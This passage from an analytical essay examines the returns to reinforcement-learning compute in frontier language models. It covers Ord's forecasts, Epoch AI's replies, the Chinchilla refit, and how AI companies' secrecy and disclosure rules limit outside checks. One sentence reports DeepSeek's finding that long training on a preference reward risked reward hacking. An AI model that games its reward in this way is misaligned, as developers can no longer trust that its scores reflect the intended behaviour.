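Ord suggests that the step from o1 to o3 might have resembled the first row. In that case, OpenAI would have spent about 9% more on training for the same benefit as tripling the length of every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same benefit requires 5.5 times the total training cost. Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while no more than doubling the total cost of training. RL compute can't grow that much again without raising the total cost far more.

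A company that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining may still save money by scaling RL further. By Ord's exchange rate, raising RL tenfold gives the same improvement as tripling the length of the model's answers. The extra RL adds 9 times the cost of pretraining, while the longer answers add twice the current cost of running the model. More RL is therefore cheaper if running the model over its lifetime would otherwise cost more than 4.5 times as much as pretraining. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so some may well pass this threshold.

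The next tenfold increase adds 90 times the cost of pretraining. To justify it, spending on running the model would have to exceed 45 times the cost of pretraining, which is likely for few models. Companies might therefore reasonably pay for one large increase beyond parity, and perhaps a second if their sales grow quickly.

In his October essay, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, from a further tenfold increase in RL. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. Both versions include the phrase "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Total training compute is growing fourfold a year, so an extra tenfold increase could add more than a year and a half of progress.

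### Can longer answers replace RL?

Another commenter on Ord's essay objected that RL both improves a model's answers at a given length and raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. The commenter argued that GPT-4 with a huge amount of test-time compute would still do worse than GPT-5 with the same amount. The commenter also asked whether xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by giving the version without RL 100 times the test-time compute, as an exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 seems to imply.

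Ord agreed that RL lets a model make good use of longer answers. But he argued that most of the benefit comes through those longer answers, so a company pays for the RL once and then pays again every time someone uses the model. This reply makes sense, but it means the exchange rate applies only to models that have already learned to reason, on problems they can sometimes solve. If a model can't solve a problem with any number of tokens, no amount of test-time compute is equivalent to the RL that would teach it how.

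Some such problems exist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives examples that include many of the long software tasks that the research organisation METR uses to test AI systems. But the reply agrees with Ord that RL makes these tasks possible largely by letting the model use longer outputs.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Anthropic model that he assumed was its base. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the base model fell below it. He credited that gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to the answers being up to 30 times as long.

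| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had used the same data and split the gain about evenly between training and longer outputs. Ord measures the gain in percentage points, while Epoch AI measures it in equivalent pretraining compute. They also differ on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking switched off, which still writes two to three times as many tokens as the earlier model. Epoch AI credits all of that version's improvement to training, whereas Ord credits part of it to length.

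Neither split shows what the next tenfold increase in RL would bring. RL made the longer answers much more useful, and most of its benefit depended on them, so how to divide the credit is partly a matter of convention. Ord also recognised that the more important comparison was between successive reasoning models, and that outsiders couldn't use it to isolate the effect of RL because public models combine extra RL with other improvements.

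In the discussion, Ord said his main claim was narrower than some readers had thought. He was arguing that compute would drive progress less than before, though progress could continue for other reasons. He conceded that a sentence near the end of the essay was stronger than he had intended. In October he had written that we "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and in November the wording was "may be losing".

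### Why would RL have a shallower slope?

Ord also offered a reason to expect poor returns, which he had set out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pretraining, the model can learn at most 16 bits of information from each token at the start and about 3 bits later on. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In RL, a reward for a right or wrong answer provides at most one bit for the whole rollout. If the rollout is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about a thirty-thousandth of the 3 bits per token later in pretraining. For agents whose rollouts run to a million tokens, the gap is about a hundred times wider.

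The commenter who had guessed at the lower exponents pointed out a flaw in this explanation. If RL always needs 30,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve moves to the right on a logarithmic axis but keeps the same slope. For the slope to fall, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on.

The commenter suggested three ways this could happen:

- Rollouts get longer, so each bit takes more tokens.
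- The model gets more answers right, so each reward is less surprising. A model that succeeds half the time gets one bit per rollout, and a model that succeeds nine times in ten gets about half a bit.
- The model learns peculiarities of its training problems that don't help on the benchmark.

Ord accepted that his explanation did not have the right form to account for the whole effect, and he calculated how much of it longer rollouts could explain. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as it roughly did for R1-Zero, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. This would account for the upper end of the commenter's guess, that a gain equal to one GPT generation takes 10,000 times the RL compute, but not for Ord's estimate of 1,000,000 times.

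If this explanation is right, companies could also improve the slope by limiting the length of rollouts, though some hard problems need long ones, or by buying more and better training problems. The commenter argued that companies expanded compute first because it was cheap while RL was small. As RL compute becomes a large expense, collecting problems becomes the better investment, and the slope should move part of the way back towards that of pretraining. The argument is plausible, but there are no public figures from a large company to test it.

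### Have RL methods improved since o3?

Epoch AI makes a similar case in a February 2026 reply. It considers the data behind Ord's slopes thin, and points out that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently for o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the total cost. It expects methods have improved considerably since then, mostly through better and more varied training tasks.

Epoch AI cites, for example, an open study in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If OpenAI had doubled the slope of its o1 chart, a tenfold increase in RL compute would be worth slightly more than a tenfold increase in test-time compute. With r = 1, Ord's figure of a million would fall to 1,000. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the open study used far less compute than o1 or o3, and a method that improves quickly early in training can still level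 off at a low score.

An improvement that saves the same proportion of compute at every score leaves the slope unchanged but reduces the compute a company needs to buy. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by 1.4. Together they would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years without any increase in spending. Ord's six tenfold increases would then take about ten years, and the commenter's three about five. The post doesn't establish that RL methods improve at the same rate as AI methods in general, and nobody has published a measured rate for RL at a large company.

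Epoch AI also disputes that longer answers will stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year. That may be too high, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks.

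If a new model needs 30 times as many tokens, costs falling at that rate would cancel the increase in about a year and a half to two years, so customers who can wait will pay much less. But Ord is worried about the cost of the newest model, which will always be expensive if each generation needs longer answers than the last.

Ord had already allowed for falling costs in the discussion of his essay. He expected efficiency to improve about threefold a year, so companies could use three times as many tokens each year at the same price. To increase token use faster than that, they would have to charge more. A $20 monthly subscription costs less than $1 a day, and Ord put the upper limit for most people in the near future at about $10 a day, or perhaps $30 if they also used AI much more. His critic replied that people would pay much more for a model that could complete longer and more valuable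 tasks. Ord thought this possible for specialist uses such as programming, though he was sceptical even there.

### What does 2026 show?

It is too early to judge Ord's forecast of a slowdown. In February 2026, he wrote in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* that his predictions were more about "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected a lot of new compute to arrive and saw room for research and engineering improvements. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore compatible with his view.

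Progress has continued at about its earlier rate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's newer model 167, a rise of about 16 points a year.

This result is evidence against the prediction that RL would run out of useful gains straight after GPT-5, but it gives little evidence about the returns to RL compute. OpenAI might have raised RL compute a hundredfold and got returns as poor as Ord predicted, or tripled it and used it much more efficiently. Better pretraining could also have produced some of the gain. The index would look the same in each case, and OpenAI has not published the RL compute of either model.

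The index also leaves out the cost of answering each question. In the February discussion, Ord said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's results kept improving partly because companies were spending more on test-time compute. He was concerned that this compute would become too expensive, which a benchmark that leaves out cost might not show.

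## What does the secrecy do to a science of scaling?

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI found an error in one of the best-known scaling laws, from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper. They had no table of the training runs, but the paper included a scatter plot with numbered axes. They recovered roughly half of the runs by measuring the positions of the dots, refitted the formula and found that the published constants didn't match the plotted data.

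*Chinchilla Scaling* explains how they did it:

1. They saved the paper in a file format that stores each dot as a position and a colour.
2. They converted the positions into model size and training FLOP, using the labels on the axes.
3. They converted the colours into loss, using the colour scale beside the plot.
4. They fitted the paper's formula to 240 dots. The formula also needs the number of training tokens, which follows from the other two quantities by the rule FLOP = 6 × N × D.
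5. They compared their constants with DeepMind's, and with the model DeepMind had actually built.

The data were rough. The model-size axis had labels but no tick marks, so the team assumed each value lined up with the middle of its label. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01.

DeepMind's published formula implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, as its other two methods recommended. With Chinchilla's compute, a developer who followed the formula would have trained a model of about 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, instead of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion. The refitted formula gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. DeepMind also reported that one exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Epoch AI calculated that such precision would take about 600,000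 training runs, and DeepMind probably did fewer than 500.

There were two causes. DeepMind had rounded another exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated one term of the formula by about 13% for a typical dataset. Epoch AI found the longer value in comments DeepMind left in the paper's source file. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

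Sun and Xiao (2026) checked the paper again in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*. They decoded 115 dots from another of its charts by reading the drawing instructions in the file. Their confidence interval for the exponent was more than 40 times as wide as DeepMind's, so noise in Epoch AI's measurements can't explain the correction.

Hoffmann and colleagues put their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues down partly to the learning-rate schedule. Researchers have since found other reasons, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists several. Porian and colleagues resolved the disagreement by changing how they counted the last layer's compute, how long they warmed up the training and how they tuned it for each model size. Pearce and Song traced much of the disagreement to the parameters that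 Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count. The 2025 paper then varied the Chinchilla analysis in different ways and found its main advice robust.

### Which steps would fail on the o1 chart?

Sun and Xiao's program works out an axis's scale from the numbers beside its tick marks. If it can't find a scale that fits, it reports the chart as uncalibrated, as it would for OpenAI's o1 training panel. A person can still work out ratios of compute from the spacing of that panel's small tick marks.

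| Step | Chinchilla plot | o1 training panel |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the dots | Works | Works |
| Read each result | Loss, from the colours | AIME accuracy, from the vertical axis |
| Read the compute | FLOP | Ratios only |
| Read the model size | Works | Fails, because OpenAI gave no size |
| Refit the formula | All five constants | The slope, but not the height of the line |
| Compare with the developer's own fit | Works | Fails, because OpenAI published no formula |

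If OpenAI fitted a formula to these data points and made DeepMind's mistake, nobody outside the company could find the error. If OpenAI labeled a single tick on the compute axis with a number, outsiders could work out the rest of the axis, but they would still lack the model size and OpenAI's formula.

Outsiders can try to check the last dot by giving the finished model the same exam, but only while the company still offers that model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies change models without always announcing it and later retire them. One study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that scores on a test of recognising prime numbers had shifted by as much as 60%. Nobody can repeat that study on GPT-3.5, because both versions are no longer available.

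### What can outsiders not test?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed model, which outsiders can use only by sending it text and reading its replies, can still prove that a problem is solvable by some system. Explaining why the model does well is much harder, because outsiders can't separate the language model from the hidden instructions, filters and tools around it. Michaelov and colleagues count research on scaling laws as explanatory work.

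The o1 training panel, if OpenAI plotted it honestly, also shows that at least one RL method kept raising a model's score as compute increased a hundredfold. Outsiders cannot verify five further claims about the run.

The most obvious effect of the secrecy is that outsiders don't know how much compute went into training. Rough estimates of o1's RL compute range from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and its cost in dollars is just as uncertain.

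A missing unit doesn't necessarily hide the ceiling. In the S-shaped formula from the ScaleRL study, changing the unit of compute changes only C_mid, the compute at which the model has made half its gain. The ceiling, A, stays the same. A chart without units could reveal a ceiling if the run continued until the score levelled off. OpenAI's dots stop while the score is still rising, so they fit many different ceilings.

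Outsiders also don't know how much the base model contributes. Shen and colleagues found in their chess experiments that better pretraining made the RL slope steeper, so some of o1's slope may come from a pretrained model that OpenAI hasn't named.

Leaving out failed runs could distort the chart in ways readers can't see. If the scores of identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of ten will typically be about three points above the average. A company that plots only its best run at each level of compute will show scores its method doesn't usually reach. It can also do more small runs than large ones, so picking the best would raise the left end of the line most and make the slope look too shallow. OpenAI may not have done this, but the post doesn't include the number of runs.

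DeepSeek published some of its disappointing results. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a reward for keeping to one language made the answers easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Training too long on a reward for answers that people would prefer risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the developers want. DeepSeek therefore used that reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Such results help other researchers see which parts of a training recipe matter.

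The last claim is about what caused the improvement. To find out whether o3 beat o1 because of extra compute or a better recipe, OpenAI would need to compare four runs: the old and new recipes, each with the old and new amounts of compute. Outsiders can't run this experiment without the recipes, and no one has published a version of it.

Releasing the model's weights would not settle most of these questions, because a scaling chart describes the course of training and the weights are only its end result. Michaelov and colleagues note that answering questions about the role of training data often requires intermediate versions of the model, the data itself or both.

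### The case for withholding the numbers

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details in the GPT-4 report. In the o1 post, it said it hid the model's raw chain of thought because of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It gave no reason for leaving the compute figures off the charts.

OpenAI had a plausible competitive reason to withhold the run size. In September 2024 a rival could see from the chart that RL worked, but not whether it needed $1 million of compute or $100 million. A rival that guessed too low might have seen little improvement and given up. If OpenAI had disclosed the run size, the rival would have known what to budget without paying for experiments as OpenAI had.

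Disclosing one number can also reveal others, as a figure for o1's RL compute would reveal o3's. Loxyn SAS, a company in a different field, has made a similar argument for withholding even partial results. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes the company's software, which tries to detect new research topics early. Loxyn keeps the specification secret for commercial reasons. It also withholds results for the separate components, because they would show how the software chose the topics to consider and "offer a target for rebuilding it".

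The safety argument for secrecy is that a published recipe helps everyone who wants to train a capable model, including people who would take fewer precautions or intend harm. This is reasonable for training methods and problem sets. It is much weaker for total compute, since nobody can reproduce a run just from knowing that it took 10²⁴ FLOP. A surprisingly low figure might encourage more people to try, but DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1 has already had any such effect.

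Secrecy is also bad for safety. To anticipate the next model's abilities, people outside the companies need to know how fast scores rise with compute and how much more compute the companies can afford. Without run sizes, they can estimate only the first.

### Did rivals need the numbers?

The missing units arguably did little harm, because other researchers soon got similar results without them. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI's post. By early February 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions had released a small reasoning model called s1.

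DeepSeek's work corresponds to the training panel, since R1-Zero's AIME score also rose during RL. DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of training on worked examples because it suspected that human reasoning might limit what the model discovered. It published its method along with its results, so outsiders no longer have to rely on OpenAI's word that RL can steadily raise a model's mathematics score.

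*s1* (2025) concerns the other panel, on test-time compute. In it, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues wrote that many groups had tried to replicate o1 but none had openly reproduced a clear gain from longer thinking. They collected 1,000 questions and had Google's Gemini write a chain of reasoning for each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on these examples. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours.

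They varied the test-time compute by controlling when the model stopped thinking. If it thought for too long, they cut it off and made it answer. If it was about to stop too soon, they added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, which often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. The model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME when it stopped by itself and 57% when they made it continue. The original Qwen model had scored 27%, and o1-preview 45%.

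The gain from 50% to 57% is only two more problems out of 30. It also levelled off after Muennighoff and colleagues had extended the reasoning about six times, and the model could fall into repetitive loops if they stopped it too often from finishing. But their chart's axis gives the number of thinking tokens, so anyone can repeat the test. They also defined a measure of scaling, the average gain in score per extra token, which nobody can calculate for o1 because OpenAI's test-time panel has no token counts.

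The s1 study gives no evidence about returns to RL compute, because it used no RL and copied its reasoning from a closed model that Google had already trained. It does suggest that OpenAI had a good commercial reason to hide o1's chain of thought, since 1,000 examples were enough to produce a fairly strong imitator. The numbers on the training axis would have been far less useful for imitating o1.

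The secrecy did little to stop rivals from building reasoning models, but it has done more to prevent anyone from measuring the returns to compute. DeepSeek's chart and OpenAI's both go up, which is fairly weak replication. The slope of DeepSeek's chart can't confirm or refute the slope of OpenAI's, because DeepSeek plots training steps and started from a different base model.

Open experiments can't replace the undisclosed results because they are much smaller. The rough estimates for o3's RL compute are 70 to 7,000 times the figure for the largest ScaleRL run. The true ratio may be below 70, because the ScaleRL figure comes from counting tokens and the lowest o3 figure comes from chip-hours. But even a tenfold difference matters, since ScaleRL's results show that a recipe can perform worse at 10,000 GPU-hours and still have a higher performance ceiling. Open researchers who compare recipes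 in small runs might recommend the wrong one for a large run.

### Is this alchemy?

At the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, gave a talk in which he and Benjamin Recht described machine learning as alchemy, by which they meant work that gets practical results without explaining why its methods work. As Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wanted more controlled experiments to provide those explanations and less "trying things until they work". They wanted researchers to use the fact that a method worked as a justification only as a last resort. Their criticism was not about company secrets.

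Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* distinguishes this complaint from AI's reproducibility problem, the difficulty of repeating other people's results. For the o1 chart, OpenAI may have run careful experiments and fitted a law that predicts its models' scores. If so, its researchers have the kind of evidence Rahimi and Recht asked for, but readers of the chart don't, because they can't repeat the experiments or inspect the fit.

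Small details can matter a lot in both cases. One failure Rahimi described in his talk came from software that rounded a training setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. A colleague later traced the cause, and Recht reclassified the example as a software bug. DeepMind's rounded exponent was a similar error. People could find both errors because they had the relevant details.

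In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the alchemy charge insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the charge dangerous, because he believed the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with neater mathematics, even though neural networks worked well in practice.

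LeCun compared Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, whose work helped to found thermodynamics. A defender of OpenAI could similarly argue that the company built something useful and that a full explanation can come later.

This is a good reply to someone who demands a theory of RL before anyone may use it, but it works less well against a request for the compute figures. OpenAI presumably has these, since it plotted them, and could publish them without any new theory. LeCun also compared researchers who keep to provable methods to someone looking for lost keys under a street light after losing them elsewhere. Open research on RL scaling has a similar problem, because researchers study the small runs they can afford and hope the results carry over to large ones.

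Whether a pattern a company finds in private counts as shared knowledge depends on how much of it others have seen for themselves. It is now shared knowledge that scores rise with the logarithm of RL compute over some range, because DeepSeek and several open groups have observed something like this in their own runs. But the claim that o1 gained about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase is still OpenAI's testimony. Ord and others can reason from it, but outsiders can't correct it as they could the Chinchilla formula.

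### Who gets to see the compute figures?

European law requires companies to disclose more than OpenAI's charts do, though mostly not to the public. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to the AI Office, which supervises such models, and to companies that build them into other products. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, but the summary does not cover compute.

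The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard documentation form, and companies that sign the code commit to keeping the information up to date. They also commit to giving it to the AI Office on request, according to the wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. *The EU AI Act and general purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, adds that the form covers how the company trained the model and that confidentiality safeguards apply. These provisions would not give a researcher who wanted to check a scaling chart any right to see the completed form.

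Compute also determines which rules apply. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of "cumulative computation", and the developer must then notify the Commission. "Cumulative" suggests that RL counts along with pretraining, but the word alone doesn't show whether to include failed runs, or RL on a separate model whose answers the final model learned from. The European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of its July guidelines to calculating training compute.

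DeepSeek's V4 shows how much the counting rules can matter. The 6 × N × D rule puts the larger V4 model's pretraining at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Another 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of pretraining, would take it over. Whether the model crosses the threshold could therefore depend on whether the RL on V4's specialist models counts, though the rule is too rough to settle a difference of 3%.

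Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* notes that the Commission considers training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but the most suitable one for now. A regulator needs only the total compute to use this proxy, while someone studying RL would need it split by training stage, preferably with scores from several points during training.

California has enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but no known U.S. state law requires companies to publish the compute used in an RL run.

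Voluntary disclosure has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, nine of which concern compute and its environmental effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* calls the whole industry "systemically opaque" about it.

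Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set a higher bar for several indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got only 14 points. But some companies also withdrew information they had published before. AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute for the 2024 index but gave no figure in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

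Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, all of which figure in the RL debate. OpenAI submitted its own report on o3, and its score fell 14 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM may have less to lose, because it sells mainly to other companies and its models don't compete directly with o3 for the highest benchmark scores.

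### What could companies disclose instead?

A company that won't publish its run sizes could still publish relative figures, release the numbers after a delay, or let an auditor see them in confidence. The table shows how each option would affect the five claims.

| Claim | Relative figures | Delayed release | Confidential audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | Not testable | Testable after the delay | Auditor can check |
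| Ceiling | Testable if the run continues until scores level off | The same, but later | Auditor can check the fit |
| Influence of the base model | Testable only with runs on several base models | The same, but later | Auditor can check if the company has such runs |
| Failed runs | Their share of total compute, on the company's word | Testable if the company releases its records | Auditor can check |
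| Recipe or compute | Testable if both recipes appear on one axis | The same, but later | Auditor can check if the company has such runs |

Relative figures would be the easiest for companies to disclose. OpenAI could set o1's final RL compute to 1, give the position and score of every dot, and state how many runs they came from. Readers could then calculate the slope and its uncertainty, fit both a straight line and an S-shaped curve, and see whether o3 continued o1's line. Giving RL compute as a multiple of pretraining compute, with both measured in FLOP, would help even more and would remove much of the confusion over claims like xAI's "pretraining scale". But outsiders who knew the base model could estimate its pretraining compute and work out the size of the RL run, so a company that wanted to hide that size might refuse.

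Sealed predictions would let outsiders test a company's scaling law without knowing the compute. Because Loxyn can't let readers rebuild its software, it seals its forecasts and fixes the rule for judging them before anyone knows the outcome. An AI company could do the same by writing down the score it expects from a planned RL run and publishing a digital fingerprint of the document. After the run it would release the document, and anyone could confirm that it matched the fingerprint. If the forecasts kept coming true, outsiders would have good evidence that the scaling law worked.

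The test would have to be public, and the company would have to open every sealed forecast, including the wrong ones. Loxyn's scheme has a public rule for judging forecasts but applies it to private material, so readers can't repeat the count exactly. Forecasts on Cursor's internal coding benchmark would have the same problem.

Delayed release has already worked once. After DeepSeek published the missing details of R1-Zero's training, readers could find the errors in Erdil's estimate. OpenAI could now do the same for o1, which is two years old. If total training compute has kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs are about 16 times bigger than when o1 came out, so a rival would learn little about OpenAI's current plans. Ideally, OpenAI would publish the figures while people can still use the model, so they can also check its scores.

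The disadvantage of a two-year delay is that people need some answers sooner. Ord made his forecast a year after the o1 post, and investors and governments were making decisions in the meantime. Arguments about the newest models would have no data until a newer generation had replaced those models.

An auditor could see everything, including the failed runs and the company's definition of RL compute, and publish only a short statement. The auditor might confirm, for example, that o3's final run used ten times o1's RL compute, or that the chart includes every completed run. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer depend entirely on the company.

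The auditor's instructions would matter as much as the access. An auditor who only compared the Chinchilla plot with DeepMind's records would probably have approved it, because nothing suggests that the plotted points were wrong. DeepMind made its mistakes when it fitted the formula and rounded the result, and Epoch AI found them by redoing the fit.
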